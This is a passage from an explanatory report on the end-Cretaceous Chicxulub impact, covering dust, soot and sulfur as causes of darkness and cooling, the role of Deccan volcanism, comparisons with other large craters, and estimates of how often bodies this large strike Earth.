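In a 2023 study, Cem Berk Senel and colleagues used laser light scattering to measure grains from the uppermost millimetres of the boundary layer at Tanis, where the last and finest fallout should be. The grains were about 0.8 to 8.0 µm wide, much finer than earlier climate models had assumed, according to the Royal Observatory of Belgium's *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise*. When the team put dust of that size into a climate model of the late Cretaceous, it stayed in the air for up to 15 years and cooled the surface by as much as 15 °C. The simulated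 dust stopped photosynthesis worldwide for almost 620 days, Senel told Discover (*Did a dust plume kill the dinosaurs*). With soot or sulfur instead, the shutdown was regional or less severe and lasted under six months.

In *Fine silicate dust from Chicxulub crater excavation shuts down photosynthesis*, Claeys, Senel and colleagues (2024) assume a dust mass of 2 × 10¹⁸ grams, or 2 trillion tonnes. Spread evenly, that is about 4 kg above every square metre of the Earth. Pressed into rock, it would make a layer about 1.5 mm thick. At many sites far from the crater, the boundary clay is only a few millimetres thick and more than half of it is spherules, so it has room for little more dust than this. In the model, photosynthesis first returned to normal in the southern summer, about 1.7 years after the impact, so life in the southern hemisphere may have begun to recover sooner.

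Three years earlier, Clay Tabor and colleagues had reached a different answer in *Causes and Climatic Consequences of the Impact Winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (2020), where only soot from widespread fires could keep light too low for photosynthesis for many months. Tabor put the shutdown of photosynthesis at almost two years in *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020). The two groups used the same figure for sulfur and the same mass of dust, so the table shows how much the results depend on the models.

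| Material | Tabor and colleagues (2020) | Senel and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | Almost two years without photosynthesis | Under six months, regional or less severe |
| Sulfur (325 billion tonnes) | Cooling of 14 °C in the first four years | Cooling of 24 °C in the first 18 months; photosynthesis stops for under six months |
| Dust (2,000 billion tonnes) | Falls out within a few months | Up to 15 years aloft; almost 620 days without photosynthesis |

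Much of the disagreement about dust comes from whether the grains stick together. Tabor's group modelled even finer, iron-rich particles and let them collide and clump, and the clumps soon fell out of the air. The Belgian simulations, as of 2022, left out clumping, so every grain stayed up for as long as its size allowed. With 4 kg of dust over each square metre, the grains would have been crowded, so this omission probably makes the simulated darkness too long. The grain sizes also come from a single site, Tanis, but the dust there reached the ground as fine grains, which is hard to explain if it had all clumped on the way down. Tabor called the dust study "fascinating" in Lopatka's *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs* and noted that it contrasts with the earlier results on soot.

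The iridium layer inside the crater provides some independent support for a long fallout. It suggests that fine material from the asteroid took less than 20 years to settle, which fits the 15 years in the model, but it does not establish that the air was dark for all that time.

The soot hypothesis does not require global wildfires. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, proposed that the asteroid hit oil-rich rock and threw the soot directly into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. Hu and colleagues disagree about the source, but in their simulations the climate responds in much the same way wherever the soot came from. Both groups most need to know how much soot stayed up, and for how long.

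Dust stops photosynthesis for about 20 months in one model but not in another, and the same is true of soot. The impact produced both, along with sulfur. It is quite possible that neither dust nor soot was needed on its own, and that the usual practice of testing the materials one at a time exaggerates the dispute.

### How cold was it, and how much sulfur was there?

The rock at Chicxulub contained a lot of anhydrite, a calcium sulfate mineral that gives off sulfur gases when a strong shock breaks it down. For years many researchers thought the cold these gases caused was the main killer. But estimates of the amount of sulfur ranged from 6 to 4,300 billion tonnes, because they depended on assumptions about how much anhydrite the asteroid hit and how strong a shock it takes to release the gas. Most recent models used 325 ± 130 billion tonnes, a figure from a 2017 simulation of the impact.

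Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction associated with the Chicxulub*, measured the sulfur that came back down instead. They used the ratio of heavy sulfur-34 to ordinary sulfur-32, which geochemists express as a difference from a standard in parts per thousand. Anhydrite from drill cores in and around the crater averages +18.5 on this scale. The old bogs and lake beds of western North America are much lower, so sulfur from Mexico stands out against the local background. If the sulfur in a sample comes from just these two sources, the share from the impact is

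share = (sample − background) / (target − background)

At Tanis the ratio rises from about −6 to 5 as the amount of sulfur increases, so at the peak about 11/24.5, or 45%, of the sulfur would have come from the target rock. The team added up the impact sulfur through the whole layer to get an amount per unit of area, then multiplied by the Earth's surface area to get a global total. The team's five sites gave totals between 48 and 104 billion tonnes, with an average of 67 ± 39. This average is about 130 grams per square metre of the Earth's surface, and roughly a fifth of the 2017 figure.

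The method avoids most of the guesswork about the impact, but it has weaknesses. All five sites are in North America, 3,000 to 4,300 km from the crater, and two of them are only 2.5 km apart. The team had to leave out its marine sites because bacteria on the sea floor had altered the isotopes. Similar bacteria in bogs, or water that carried sulfate away, would make the total too low. Rodiouchkina and colleagues answer that such losses would differ from place to place, whereas the five results agree fairly well. That agreement is reasonable evidence against large losses after the sulfur landed, but weaker evidence that as much sulfur fell on Africa or Australia as on Montana.

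They also give reasons why the simulated figures may be too high. The anhydrite seems to be patchy, and the 2016 core from the peak ring contains almost none. Some of the gas would also have recombined with calcium oxide in the cooling plume and never reached the upper air. In laboratory experiments, 30 to 60% of the gas recombined.

Less sulfur should mean a milder winter, but the cooling would not shrink by the same factor of five. One early climate study found that sulfur beyond about 30 billion tonnes made little further difference. The choice of climate model seems to matter at least as much as the amount of sulfur. Rodiouchkina and colleagues' table of earlier work includes a simulation that used a 1990s sulfur estimate, well under 325 billion tonnes, and produced 27 to 30 °C of cooling. That is about twice the cooling in Tabor's model, which used more sulfur. The team did not rerun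 a climate model with the new figure, so how mild the winter was is still a matter of judgement.

How much of the sulfur reached the stratosphere is just as uncertain. Sulfate in the lower air rains out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can last for years. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* considers impacts into different kinds of rock. In its lower case, at most 910 million tonnes of sulfate survive in the stratosphere and cool the planet by 1 to 7 °C. In its higher case, the cooling for sulfur-rich rock is 3 to 14 °C. Sixty-seven billion tonnes of sulfur would make about 200 billion tonnes of sulfate, over 200 times the lower case's maximum.

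Some of the sulfur certainly reached the stratosphere. In *Massive perturbations to atmospheric sulfur in the aftermath of the Chicxulub impact*, Junium, Zerkle and colleagues report an unusual pattern of sulfur isotopes in impact debris from the Gulf Coastal Plain of North America. Ultraviolet light produces this pattern, and little of that light gets below the ozone layer. The pattern continues into the sediment above the debris, and the University of St Andrews' *A sulphurous death for unlucky dinosaurs* concludes that the gases circulated for years. The isotopes don't show what share of the sulfur got that high.

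The universities involved in the 2025 study interpret it differently. In Luleå University of Technology's *Sulphur less crucial to the demise of the dinosaurs* (2025), Rodiouchkina says the planet was probably not as cold as earlier studies had shown, and the university concludes that the lack of light caused the extinction. Vrije Universiteit Brussel still calls sulfur the main cause of the cooling. Both can be true if cold was not the main cause of the extinction.

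### Centuries and longer

The impact also released carbon dioxide from limestone, and fires and rotting vegetation added more. Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer than dust or sulfate, so after those cleared, the cold gave way to a gradual warming that lasted for tens of thousands of years.

Sulfur falling from the air and some of the carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea and made it more acidic. The mix of boron isotopes in a shell depends on the acidity of the water it grew in. *Rapid ocean acidification and protracted Earth system recovery followed the end-Cretaceous Chicxulub impact* (2019) uses this to show that the ocean became more acidic quickly after the impact. That counts against the view that the Deccan Traps volcanoes, which had been erupting over a long period, were the main cause of the marine extinctions. More acidic water makes it harder for plankton to build chalky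 shells, but simulations show only a moderate change at the surface, and the darkness had probably killed much of the plankton already.

When sunlight returned, plankton may have bloomed briefly. In simulations that Brugger, Feulner and colleagues describe in *A Pronounced Spike in Ocean Productivity Triggered by the Chicxulub Impact*, cooling stirred up nutrients from the deep ocean, the asteroid's dust supplied more, and the surviving plankton multiplied rapidly. Such blooms can poison the water, so this one may have harmed other life. The collapse of marine life then disturbed the ocean's carbon cycle for a long time, which helps explain why diversity recovered so slowly even though the worst conditions lasted only years.

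### Who survived?

Animals that were small, could burrow or lived in fresh water fared better than others. The survivors included mammals, turtles, crocodiles and some birds. In the Royal Observatory of Belgium's account, Johan Vellekoop, a co-author of the 2023 dust study, says species also generally survived better if they could lie dormant, as seeds, cysts or hibernating animals, or if they could eat many kinds of food, including dead organisms.

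Heat fits the pattern of survival on land well. A few centimetres of soil or water would have protected an animal from a pulse that lasted an hour or two, while a large dinosaur had nowhere to hide. Birds are harder to explain, since most neither burrow nor dive. But a species needs only one breeding population to survive, and a patchy pulse would have spared some birds by luck. If the heat was as strong everywhere as Johnson's team calculates, every surviving line of land animals must have had some members under cover when the pulse came.

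But darkness would have spared nearly the same animals. Burrowing animals often eat insects, roots and seeds, which remain available after green plants die. Small animals need less food. Many freshwater food chains begin with dead leaves and other debris washed in from the land, so they can continue for a while without sunlight. A turtle in a river was safe from the heat and also had something to eat, so its survival doesn't help much in deciding whether heat or darkness killed other animals.

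Extinctions in the sea are a better test of whether heat or darkness did the killing. Shallow-water species and plankton died out in huge numbers, and a short burst of heat from the sky could not have reached most of them. Darkness could have killed them by starving the plankton first and then whatever ate it. Brandon Johnson accepts this, and told Physics World that a long darkness after the heat could have collapsed the ocean food chain. Heat therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have killed most large animals on land before they had time to starve.

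Cold explains the extinctions less well than darkness does. In simulations by Tabor and colleagues, the sea at high latitudes cooled little more than it does in an ordinary change of seasons. They identify polar coasts and the surrounding waters as the least disrupted places, and plants and animals there were already used to dim light and large swings in temperature. Kaiho and colleagues give cold a larger role. They describe severe cooling at middle and high latitudes and drought nearer the equator, a combination they argue matches where species died and survived. The two accounts may differ less on land, far from the moderating effect of the sea. A firm test would need good fossil records from many latitudes, but the record of land animals at the boundary is best in North America.

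### Which of these disagreements matter for people?

The dispute over heat affects how deadly and destructive the first day of an extinction-scale strike would be. If Johnson's team is right, the heat could kill nearly everyone caught outdoors, even on the other side of the world, and then set fire to fields, forests and probably many buildings. If the earlier studies are right, the heat would still be deadly in the open over large areas, but many towns and crops would not burn. For protection in either case, people would need to be underground or behind thick walls for a few hours, with some defence against fire and smoke, and they would need to know when to go in.

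None of that would help with the darkness. If photosynthesis stopped for 620 days, farmers everywhere would lose at least one full growing season and most of another, and crops might fail for years afterwards because of the cold. People would need stored food or food produced without sunlight. For planning, how long the darkness and cold last matters far more than whether soot or dust blocks the light, and the models' estimates still range from a few months to more than a decade.

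A strike like Chicxulub looks unlikely today to cause the much worse outcome of a frozen planet, where ice covers even the tropics and does not melt when the air clears. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, a 2024 modelling study, simulated an impact that released 200 billion tonnes of sulfur dioxide. That contains 100 billion tonnes of sulfur, close to the top of Rodiouchkina's range. The Earth froze over when the simulation started from the climate of the last ice age, with an average temperature of 8.3 °C, but not when it started from the pre-industrial climate, at 15.1 °C. The present climate is warmer still. The winter after a strike should therefore end, and survivors would have to get through a limited number of years without normal harvests. They could prepare a shelter from the heat at a few days' notice, but gathering enough food for those years would take far longer.

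## Why did this impact cause a mass extinction when other large ones did not?

The impact may not have caused the mass extinction alone. When the asteroid struck, the volcanoes of the Deccan Traps, in what is now west-central India, were partway through about 700,000 years of eruptions that brought up more than a million cubic kilometres of magma. If these eruptions had already weakened life on Earth, the same asteroid might have killed far fewer species at a time of less volcanic activity.

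### Did volcanoes cause part of the extinction?

*Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023) links massive volcanism to the extinctions that ended the Permian and Triassic periods, which raises the question of whether it also ended the Cretaceous. Eruptions, like the impact, release sulfur and carbon dioxide. The cooling from sulfur ends within about 50 years of the last eruption, while the warming from carbon dioxide lasts far longer. Gerta Keller, who also disputes the date of the impact, has long argued that eruptions were the main cause of the end-Cretaceous extinction.

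In 2019 two teams published new dates for the lava. Blair Schoene and colleagues measured the decay of uranium to lead in zircon crystals and found four pulses of eruption. One, the Poladpur pulse, began roughly 100,000 years before the extinction and peaked about 30,000 years before it, at 5 to 10 cubic kilometres of lava a year. Courtney Sprain and colleagues used argon dating and found a steadier flow (O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues, 2024, *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*). A strong pulse just before the boundary could have harmed life quickly, giving species less time to adjust than a steady flow would have.

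Neither set of dates shows how the eruptions affected the climate. Magma can release carbon dioxide underground without erupting, so the gas may have escaped at a different time from the lava. In *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, Hull, Bornemann and colleagues (2020) therefore dated the gas release by comparing ancient temperatures with models of the carbon cycle. The evidence favoured a major release that began and ended well before the impact, and only the impact coincided with the extinction.

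O'Connor's team reconstructed temperatures on land from molecules preserved in lignite, a soft brown coal. The molecules come from the cell membranes of peat bacteria, which adjust them to the temperature. Two lignite beds 750 km apart, in North Dakota and Colorado, record much the same history. The air warmed by about 3 °C over the last 100,000 years of the Cretaceous. Around the peak of the Poladpur pulse it cooled by 2 to 5 °C for less than 10,000 years, then warmed again several thousand years before the asteroid hit. Peat smooths out short events, so the cold may have been briefer and more severe than these figures suggest. Still, of the 17 kinds of flowering plant present at the North Dakota site before the cold spell, 15 survived until the boundary or beyond.

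The largest effects on the ocean seem to have come earlier still. Fresh basalt is low in osmium-187, so when a lot of it weathers, the share of that isotope in seawater drops. Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues found two such drops, 66.49 and 66.28 million years ago (*Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, 2025). The deep sea warmed by 3 to 4 °C around the second drop, but had cooled to about its earlier temperature just before the impact. Sulfur-rich eruptions also seem to have begun about 66.07 million years ago, and may have stressed life shortly before the asteroid struck.

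If the volcanoes and the asteroid both caused extinctions, species should disappear in two steps. Petersen, Dutton and Lohmann (2016), in *End-Cretaceous extinction in Antarctica linked to both Deccan volcanism and meteorite impact*, report two pulses of extinction on Seymour Island. Fossil shells there indicate that each pulse coincided with warming, of 7.8 ± 3.3 °C when the eruptions began and a smaller amount at the impact. *Recognition of a likely two phased extinction at the K-Pg boundary* also favours two steps in Antarctica. But the last known fossil of a rare species is usually older than its extinction, so a sudden extinction can look gradual. Other work on Antarctic marine fossils fits a single catastrophe, according to Chiarenza, Farnsworth and colleagues (2020) in *Asteroid impact, not volcanism, caused the end-Cretaceous dinosaur extinction*.

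The same problem complicates the argument in *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*. Even if dinosaurs were in decline, the volcanoes may not have been the cause, because sea level, climate and habitats were also changing.

Chiarenza and colleagues tested both the impact and the Deccan eruptions in a climate model. They used fossils from nine groups of dinosaurs to work out which climates dinosaurs could live in, then mapped where such climates would remain. They dimmed the Sun by 5% to imitate extreme eruptions. This cooled the land by almost 10 °C, about twice the most that other researchers think the Deccan eruptions could have caused. Much of the habitat vanished, but some remained in the tropics, and warming from volcanic carbon dioxide increased the habitat. Dimming the Sun by 15%, which is within the range they considered for the impact, left no habitat.

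In a more detailed simulation of the impact, the land averaged −30 °C over the three coldest years. Adding carbon dioxide from the volcanoes made the winter about 4 °C milder on land and shortened the recovery from 30 years to 20, so the eruptions may even have helped some species survive. The simulated winter is probably too harsh, since the global average temperature fell by more than 36 °C, compared with 14 to 30 °C in other groups' simulations. This affects only the evidence that the asteroid caused the extinction, because the result for the volcanoes comes from separate runs.

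*Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns* (Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) simulated 99 types of marine plankton for a century after the impact. A type died out when its total mass fell below that of one individual, which made large plankton more vulnerable. Without any volcanic eruptions in the model, 78% of the types died out, and the pattern of losses resembled the fossil record. Reduced sunlight alone caused most of the losses, while added carbon dioxide had almost no effect. The model takes its darkness from the simulations by Senel and colleagues, which may keep dust in the air too long, and it leaves out direct harm from ocean acidification.

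The impact alone was therefore very likely enough to cause the mass extinction. The volcanoes may have made some species scarcer beforehand and affected how quickly life recovered.

### What did other large impacts do?

If one impact could cause a mass extinction, other large ones might have done so too. *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time* (Schmieder and Kring, 2020) lists 200 proven craters and impact sites and gives the best available age for each. The table shows the six largest well-dated craters of the past 250 million years, plus Chesapeake Bay.

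| Crater | Age (millions of years) | Width (km) | Rough width of the body (km) | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicxulub, Mexico | 66.05 | 180 | 12–14 | About three-quarters of species |
| Popigai, Russia | 36.6 ± 0.9 | 100 | 6–7 | No mass extinction |
| Manicouagan, Canada | 215.6 | 85–100 | 5 | Small but measurable |
| Puchezh-Katunki, Russia | 192–196 | 80 | 5 | No mass extinction |
| Morokweng, South Africa | 146.1 | 70 | 4–5 | Possible link, unclear |
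| Kara, Russia | 70.7 ± 2.2 | 65 | 4 | No mass extinction |
| Chesapeake Bay, United States | 34.9 ± 0.3 | 40–45 | 3 | No mass extinction |

Mani and colleagues estimate that the body that formed the Manicouagan crater was about 5 km wide, a seventeenth of the crater's width. For Chicxulub the fraction is about a fifteenth. The other body sizes in the table assume a fraction in this range, so they are rough. Crater widths are also uncertain. The Chesapeake crater widened to about 85 km as its sides collapsed, and Kornei (2020), *Asteroid impact, not volcanism, likely spelled dinosaurs’ end*, gives Morokweng's width as 130 km.

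Popigai, the largest crater younger than Chicxulub, is the most informative comparison. The Chesapeake Bay impact followed within about 3 million years. Sediments from that time contain extra helium-3 and mineral grains from space, which suggests that Earth was passing through a shower of asteroids or comets. Yet none of the five great mass extinctions happened near that time.

Manicouagan formed about 14 million years before the end of the Triassic, too early to have caused the mass extinction then. Schmieder and Kring do connect it with a small extinction at about the same time, which may mean that a body 5 km wide can do lasting harm to life without causing a mass extinction. Morokweng dates from close to the end of the Jurassic, when there was another extinction that is not one of the five usually recognized mass extinctions. Kunio Kaiho, a geologist at Tohoku University, told Kornei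 that researchers have not yet clarified how the impact and the extinction are related.

None of the other four great mass extinctions has an accepted impact cause. Rapid glaciation probably caused the one at the end of the Ordovician. The Siljan crater in Sweden once seemed to match the Late Devonian extinction of 372 million years ago, but newer dates make the crater about 380 or 400 million years old. Volcanism is the leading explanation for the extinctions at the end of the Permian, the worst of all, and the end of the Triassic. The Araguainha crater in Brazil is close in age to the Permian extinction but only 40 km wide, probably too small for a worldwide catastrophe. Reports of shocked quartz and iridium from the end-Triassic boundary leave some room for an impact, but the Rochechouart crater in France, once a candidate, is about 5 million years too old.

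### Was it the size or the angle?

The simplest explanation is size. If the Popigai body was half as wide as the Chicxulub asteroid, it had about an eighth of the mass. Schmieder and Kring calculate that the Chicxulub asteroid accounts for about 70% of the impactor mass behind the known craters of the past 540 million years. In the Ordovician, a collision in the asteroid belt sent a swarm of bodies toward Earth. They left 22 known craters, but their combined mass was only about 0.3% of the total behind all known craters. Some researchers think this bombardment increased the variety of life.

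A threshold size between about 7 and 12 km would fit every row of the table. But no well-dated craters come from bodies in that range, so the threshold could be near either end, or the harm could increase steadily with size. In the 1990s David Raup proposed a "kill curve" that related the share of species lost to the width of the crater. David Kring later suggested a family of such curves, because the harm also depends on the climate and on what is alive at the time. One large extinction and one or two possible small ones are too few to draw even a single curve. Sudbury in Canada and Vredefort in South Africa are larger than Chicxulub, but they don't help because they formed more than a billion years before the first animal fossils.

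The angle of impact is a weaker explanation. Collins and colleagues argue that an impact at 45 to 60 degrees to the ground, their best match for Chicxulub, releases more climate-changing gas than a very shallow or nearly vertical one. But such angles are common, since a quarter of bodies arriving from random directions would hit within that range (sin² 60° − sin² 45° = 0.75 − 0.50). The amount of sedimentary rock that reaches the stratosphere also varies little with angle, by a factor of at most 1.7 between 15 and 90 degrees in the simulations that Kaiho and Naga Oshima used.

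### Was it the place?

*Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, Kaiho and Oshima's 2017 paper, argues that the asteroid hit an unusually bad place. They assumed that soot from burning organic matter in the rock was the main killer, and that a mass extinction requires the average surface temperature to fall by at least 8 to 10 °C. They then estimated how much soot the same asteroid, which they took to be 9 km wide, would have put into the stratosphere from other places:

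soot = area × thickness × density × carbon share × soot yield × surviving share

Rock gets hot enough for its organic matter to burn across a circle 70 km wide, an area of 3,850 square kilometres. The sedimentary rock at Chicxulub was about 3 km thick, which gives a volume of 11,550 cubic kilometres. At 2.3 billion tonnes per cubic kilometre, that rock weighed 27 trillion tonnes, of which about 0.5%, or 133 billion tonnes, was organic carbon. If 6.5% of the carbon became soot, and 4.2% of the soot stayed in the stratosphere and spread around the world, the soot there totalled about 360 million tonnes.

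Sedimentary rock has the same carbon share in most places outside the deep ocean, so the soot and cooling from an impact depend mainly on how thick the rock is. An impact on rock 2 km thick would produce about 240 million tonnes of soot and 8 °C of cooling, just enough for a mass extinction. When the asteroid struck, sedimentary rock 2 to 5 km thick covered 10.4% of Earth's surface, mostly along the edges of continents. Thicker rock covered another 2.1%, for a total of 12.5%, which Kaiho and Oshima round to 13%. Nearly all of the deep sea floor has less than half a kilometre of sediment, so soot from a strike there would have cooled the planet by no more than about 2 °C.

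The 13% figure is much less certain than it looks. Kaiho and Oshima chose the surviving share of 4.2% so that Chicxulub would produce the 350 million tonnes of soot they already thought had caused the extinction. The threshold for how much cooling causes a mass extinction comes from the same event. If 4 °C of cooling were enough, the dangerous share of the surface would rise to 32%. If 11 °C were needed, the share would fall to 2%, but then the soot from Chicxulub would not have been enough. The map also leaves out the thick sediment that has built up since, for example from the Himalayas, so the share today is probably somewhat higher.

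The larger uncertainty is which material caused the extinction. If it was sulfur, the impact site mattered even more, because rock rich in sulfate minerals covered only about 1% of Earth's surface. Kaiho and Oshima thought sulfur was secondary, and the lower estimate in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* supports them. If it was fine rock dust, the site mattered much less, since an impact pulverizes whatever rock it hits. Kaiho and Oshima dismissed dust as too short-lived, but it stayed in the atmosphere for years in the simulations by Senel and colleagues. Soot from forest fires would also depend little on the target rock. Hu and colleagues favour that source, although Kaiho and Oshima hold that wildfire soot does not reach the stratosphere.

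The plankton simulations are another reason to doubt the 13% figure. Ying and colleagues found that light mattered far more than temperature, so a cooling threshold may be the wrong way to predict extinctions at sea. If dust or wildfire soot caused most of the darkness, an impact this large could cause a mass extinction at sites covering much more than 13% of Earth's surface, perhaps most of it.

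The effects of size and location are hard to separate, because every other crater in the table came from a much smaller body. The best test would be an impact as large as Chicxulub on rock with little organic matter. Its crater might be gone, since plate movements have destroyed the older sea floor, but its debris should have settled worldwide. Schmieder and Kring list debris layers from the past 540 million years, and only the one from Chicxulub is worldwide. Finding another worldwide layer with no extinction at the same point in the rock record would strongly support Kaiho and Oshima.

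### How much can one case show?

Chicxulub shows that a body 10 km wide or more can cause a mass extinction, but not that such impacts usually do. It is also weak evidence of how often such bodies hit Earth. If mass extinctions caused by impacts occur at random, and there has been exactly one in 540 million years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average gap between them runs from about 100 million years to more than 20 billion.

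The frequency of strikes is even less certain, because some strikes of this size may not cause a mass extinction. If they all do, one such extinction in 540 million years suggests one strike in that time. If only 13% do, it suggests about eight strikes, or one every 70 million years, which fits the fossil record equally well.

Chicxulub may also be a poor guide to how often such impacts happen, because of a selection effect. The extinction of the dinosaurs gave mammals room to diversify, and people might not have evolved without it. If so, anyone studying past impacts was likely to find one like Chicxulub, even if such impacts are extremely rare. Craters and the asteroids now in orbit are a better guide because there are far more of them to count.

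## How often do bodies this large hit Earth?

Researchers estimate the average frequency of impacts over millions of years in two ways. They count craters on ground of known age and infer the sizes of the bodies that made them, or they count the asteroids now in orbit and calculate how often each should hit Earth. The two methods use mostly separate data. Their estimates agree well for bodies about 1 km wide but can differ several-fold for bodies 10 km wide. The asteroid-based estimate for these larger bodies has also fallen sharply and then partly recovered.

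### Counting craters

If a surface of area A has collected N craters above a certain size over a time T, then

rate = N / (A × T)

Multiplying the impact rate per square kilometre by Earth's surface area, about 510 million square kilometres, gives the worldwide rate. This includes ocean impacts, because bodies hit a square kilometre of sea about as often as a square kilometre of land.

Estimating the impact rate from craters is hard because much of Earth's surface has not kept them. Plate movements have destroyed sea floor equal to about 60% of Earth's surface in the past 200 million years, according to *The inner solar system cratering record and the evolution of impactor populations* (2014), and deep water stops smaller bodies from leaving a crater. On land, erosion wears craters away and sediment buries them. Bland and Artemieva (2006) note that craters narrower than 10 to 20 km are scarcer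 on Earth than expected from the sizes of near-Earth objects.

*The terrestrial cratering record* (Grieve and Dence, 1979) estimates how often craters over 20 km wide form on two cratons, which are old, stable parts of continents. The rate is 0.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square kilometre per year in North America and 0.33 × 10⁻¹⁴ in eastern Europe. *Estimates of Impact Flux* gives a combined rate of 0.35 ± 0.13 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 17 million square kilometres of cratons. For the whole Earth, that means one such crater about every 560,000 years, with a range of 410,000 to 890,000. The cratons would gain one only every 17 million years, so the estimate depends on a small number of craters. It also depends on how long the ground has been exposed. *A new chronology for the Moon and Mercury* (2009) uses 375 million years, although some areas may have been exposed for 450 million years and others for only 300 million.

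If an impactor is a fifteenth to a seventeenth as wide as its crater, a 20 km crater needs a body 1.2 to 1.3 km wide. The conversion is less certain for the largest craters. *On Asteroid Impacts, Crater Scaling Laws, and a Proposed Younger Surface Age* (Bottke, Vokrouhlicky and colleagues, 2016) describes computer models in which an asteroid must be more than 15 to 20 km wide to make Chicxulub, whereas Collins and colleagues needed only 12 to 14 km. Bodies 20 km wide are several times rarer than bodies 12 km wide, so the estimated impact rate depends heavily on which width is used.

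Extending the rate for 20 km craters to much larger ones is also risky. Grieve and Dence found that the number of craters falls with the square of their width. A crater 180 km wide would then be 81 times rarer than one 20 km wide, and would form about every 45 million years. About 12 should have formed in the past 540 million years, yet geologists have found only one worldwide debris layer from that time. They may have missed some, but they probably didn't miss 11. Extrapolation is even less reliable for giant bodies. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, extended two standard formulas for lunar craters to bodies 100 km wide, and one gave 0.37 impacts on Earth per billion years while the other gave 0.03.

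The same population of bodies hits the Moon, which has no oceans, weather or plate movements to erase craters, so lunar craters can show how much of Earth's record is missing. In *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019) dated lunar craters more than 10 km wide and less than a billion years old, and found that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago. Earth's craters show a similar change, which suggests that erosion is not the only reason for the shortage of large craters between 300 and 650 million years old.

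If that is right, an average over the past billion years would understate the present rate by a factor of about 1.8. But a study of craters on Mars found no such rise and concluded that the rate had most likely been constant for 600 million years, according to Universe Today. *Number of near-Earth objects and formation of lunar craters* (2020) finds that lunar craters fit the increase, but also fit a constant rate over 1.1 billion years if the long-term odds of a collision are high enough.

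Much older surfaces are a poor guide to the present impact rate. Researchers infer the size and speed of an ancient impactor from the thickness of its debris layer and the size of the beads in it, as Purdue University's *Tiny 'spherules' reveal details about Earth's asteroid impacts* explains. *Spherule layers, crater scaling laws, and the population of ancient terrestrial craters* estimates from such layers that, 3.2 to 3.5 billion years ago, bodies 10 to 100 km wide hit Earth 20 to 40 times as often as they do now.

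### Counting the asteroids in orbit

The other method is to multiply the number of asteroids above a given size by the chance that each will hit Earth in a given time. Telescope surveys miss some asteroids, so researchers first have to estimate how many.

*NEOMOD 2* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number of near-Earth objects (NEOs) using more than 220,000 sets of images taken by the Catalina Sky Survey's main telescope from 2013 to 2022. For each night, the team listed the known asteroids that should have been in the images and checked what share the survey's software had detected at each brightness. They combined this with where the telescope had pointed and how fast asteroids smear into streaks to calculate the chance of detecting an asteroid with any given orbit and brightness. If the chance for some type is one in four, each detection stands for about four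 asteroids. The team adjusted a model population until the detections it predicted matched the real ones, and got 936 ± 29 NEOs with an absolute magnitude (H) below 17.75.

An object of absolute magnitude 17.75 is 1 km wide only if its albedo is 0.14. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný and colleagues replaced this single albedo with the range measured by the WISE telescope and estimated that there are 830 ± 60 NEOs wider than 1 km, compared with 981 ± 19 in a 2011 study and about 1,000 in one from 2020. The margin of 60 doesn't account for astronomers' continuing revisions to the catalogue's brightness values. Between October 2022 and March 2023, these revisions alone cut the number of known NEOs brighter than 17.75 by 49.

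The chance of a collision depends on the orbit, so the team calculated it from simulated orbits. It rises from 1.5 in a thousand per million years for objects of magnitude 15 to 2.1 in a thousand at magnitude 20, because smaller asteroids more often end up on orbits that favour a collision. For bodies over 1 km wide, the average is about 1.9 in a thousand:

830 × 0.0019 ≈ 1.6 impacts per million years

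The full calculation gives 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years, or one about every 640,000 years. This is closer to the 560,000-year estimate from the cratons than would be expected given the uncertainties in either method. Nesvorný and colleagues also predicted how many craters the present NEOs should make on the Moon. Their result falls roughly between two standard estimates from lunar crater counts, although the counts for larger craters come from old ground that may have been hit by a different mix of bodies.

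Nugent and colleagues tested the collision odds more directly by generating 5 million artificial NEOs brighter than magnitude 22 (roughly 140 m wide or more) and following them for 150 years with JPL's orbit calculator. Three hit Earth, which works out to a 0.4% chance per million years for each object. That is about twice the figure in *NEOMOD 2*, but the difference could easily be chance, since the *NEOMOD 2* odds predict one or two hits. Estimates for objects of this size have mostly stayed within a factor of ten since 1941, which makes it unlikely that surveys have missed a large population on unusual orbits.

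### Why the rate at 10 km changed

For years, the usual estimate was that asteroids over 10 km wide hit Earth about seven times per billion years. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, traced this figure to errors in both halves of the calculation.

One error was to give large asteroids the same collision odds as small ones. Many small asteroids drift into the strong resonance at the main belt's inner edge, which puts them on orbits from which more than 1% eventually hit Earth. Large asteroids barely drift and instead leave the belt through many weak resonances spread across it. About half of the large near-Earth asteroids come from the outer belt. These have wide orbits and last only about half a million years in near-Earth space, compared with 1.6 million for asteroids from farther in. In the simulations, no asteroid that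 started beyond 2.8 au hit a planet. On average, each large asteroid's chance of hitting Earth was about 0.7 per billion years, half the value for small ones.

The older estimate also counted too many asteroids. It assumed that five near-Earth asteroids were over 10 km wide, based on their brightness. Infrared measurements put two of them, Ivar and Eric, at just over 8 km. A third, Don Quixote, is very likely a worn-out comet on a wide orbit that seldom brings it near Earth. That leaves Ganymed, about 38 km wide, and Eros, about 17 km. Even two is more than the simulations' average of 1.1 ± 0.5 at any time. The table shows the effect of each correction.

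| Calculation | Asteroids over 10 km | Hits per asteroid per billion years | Total hits per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
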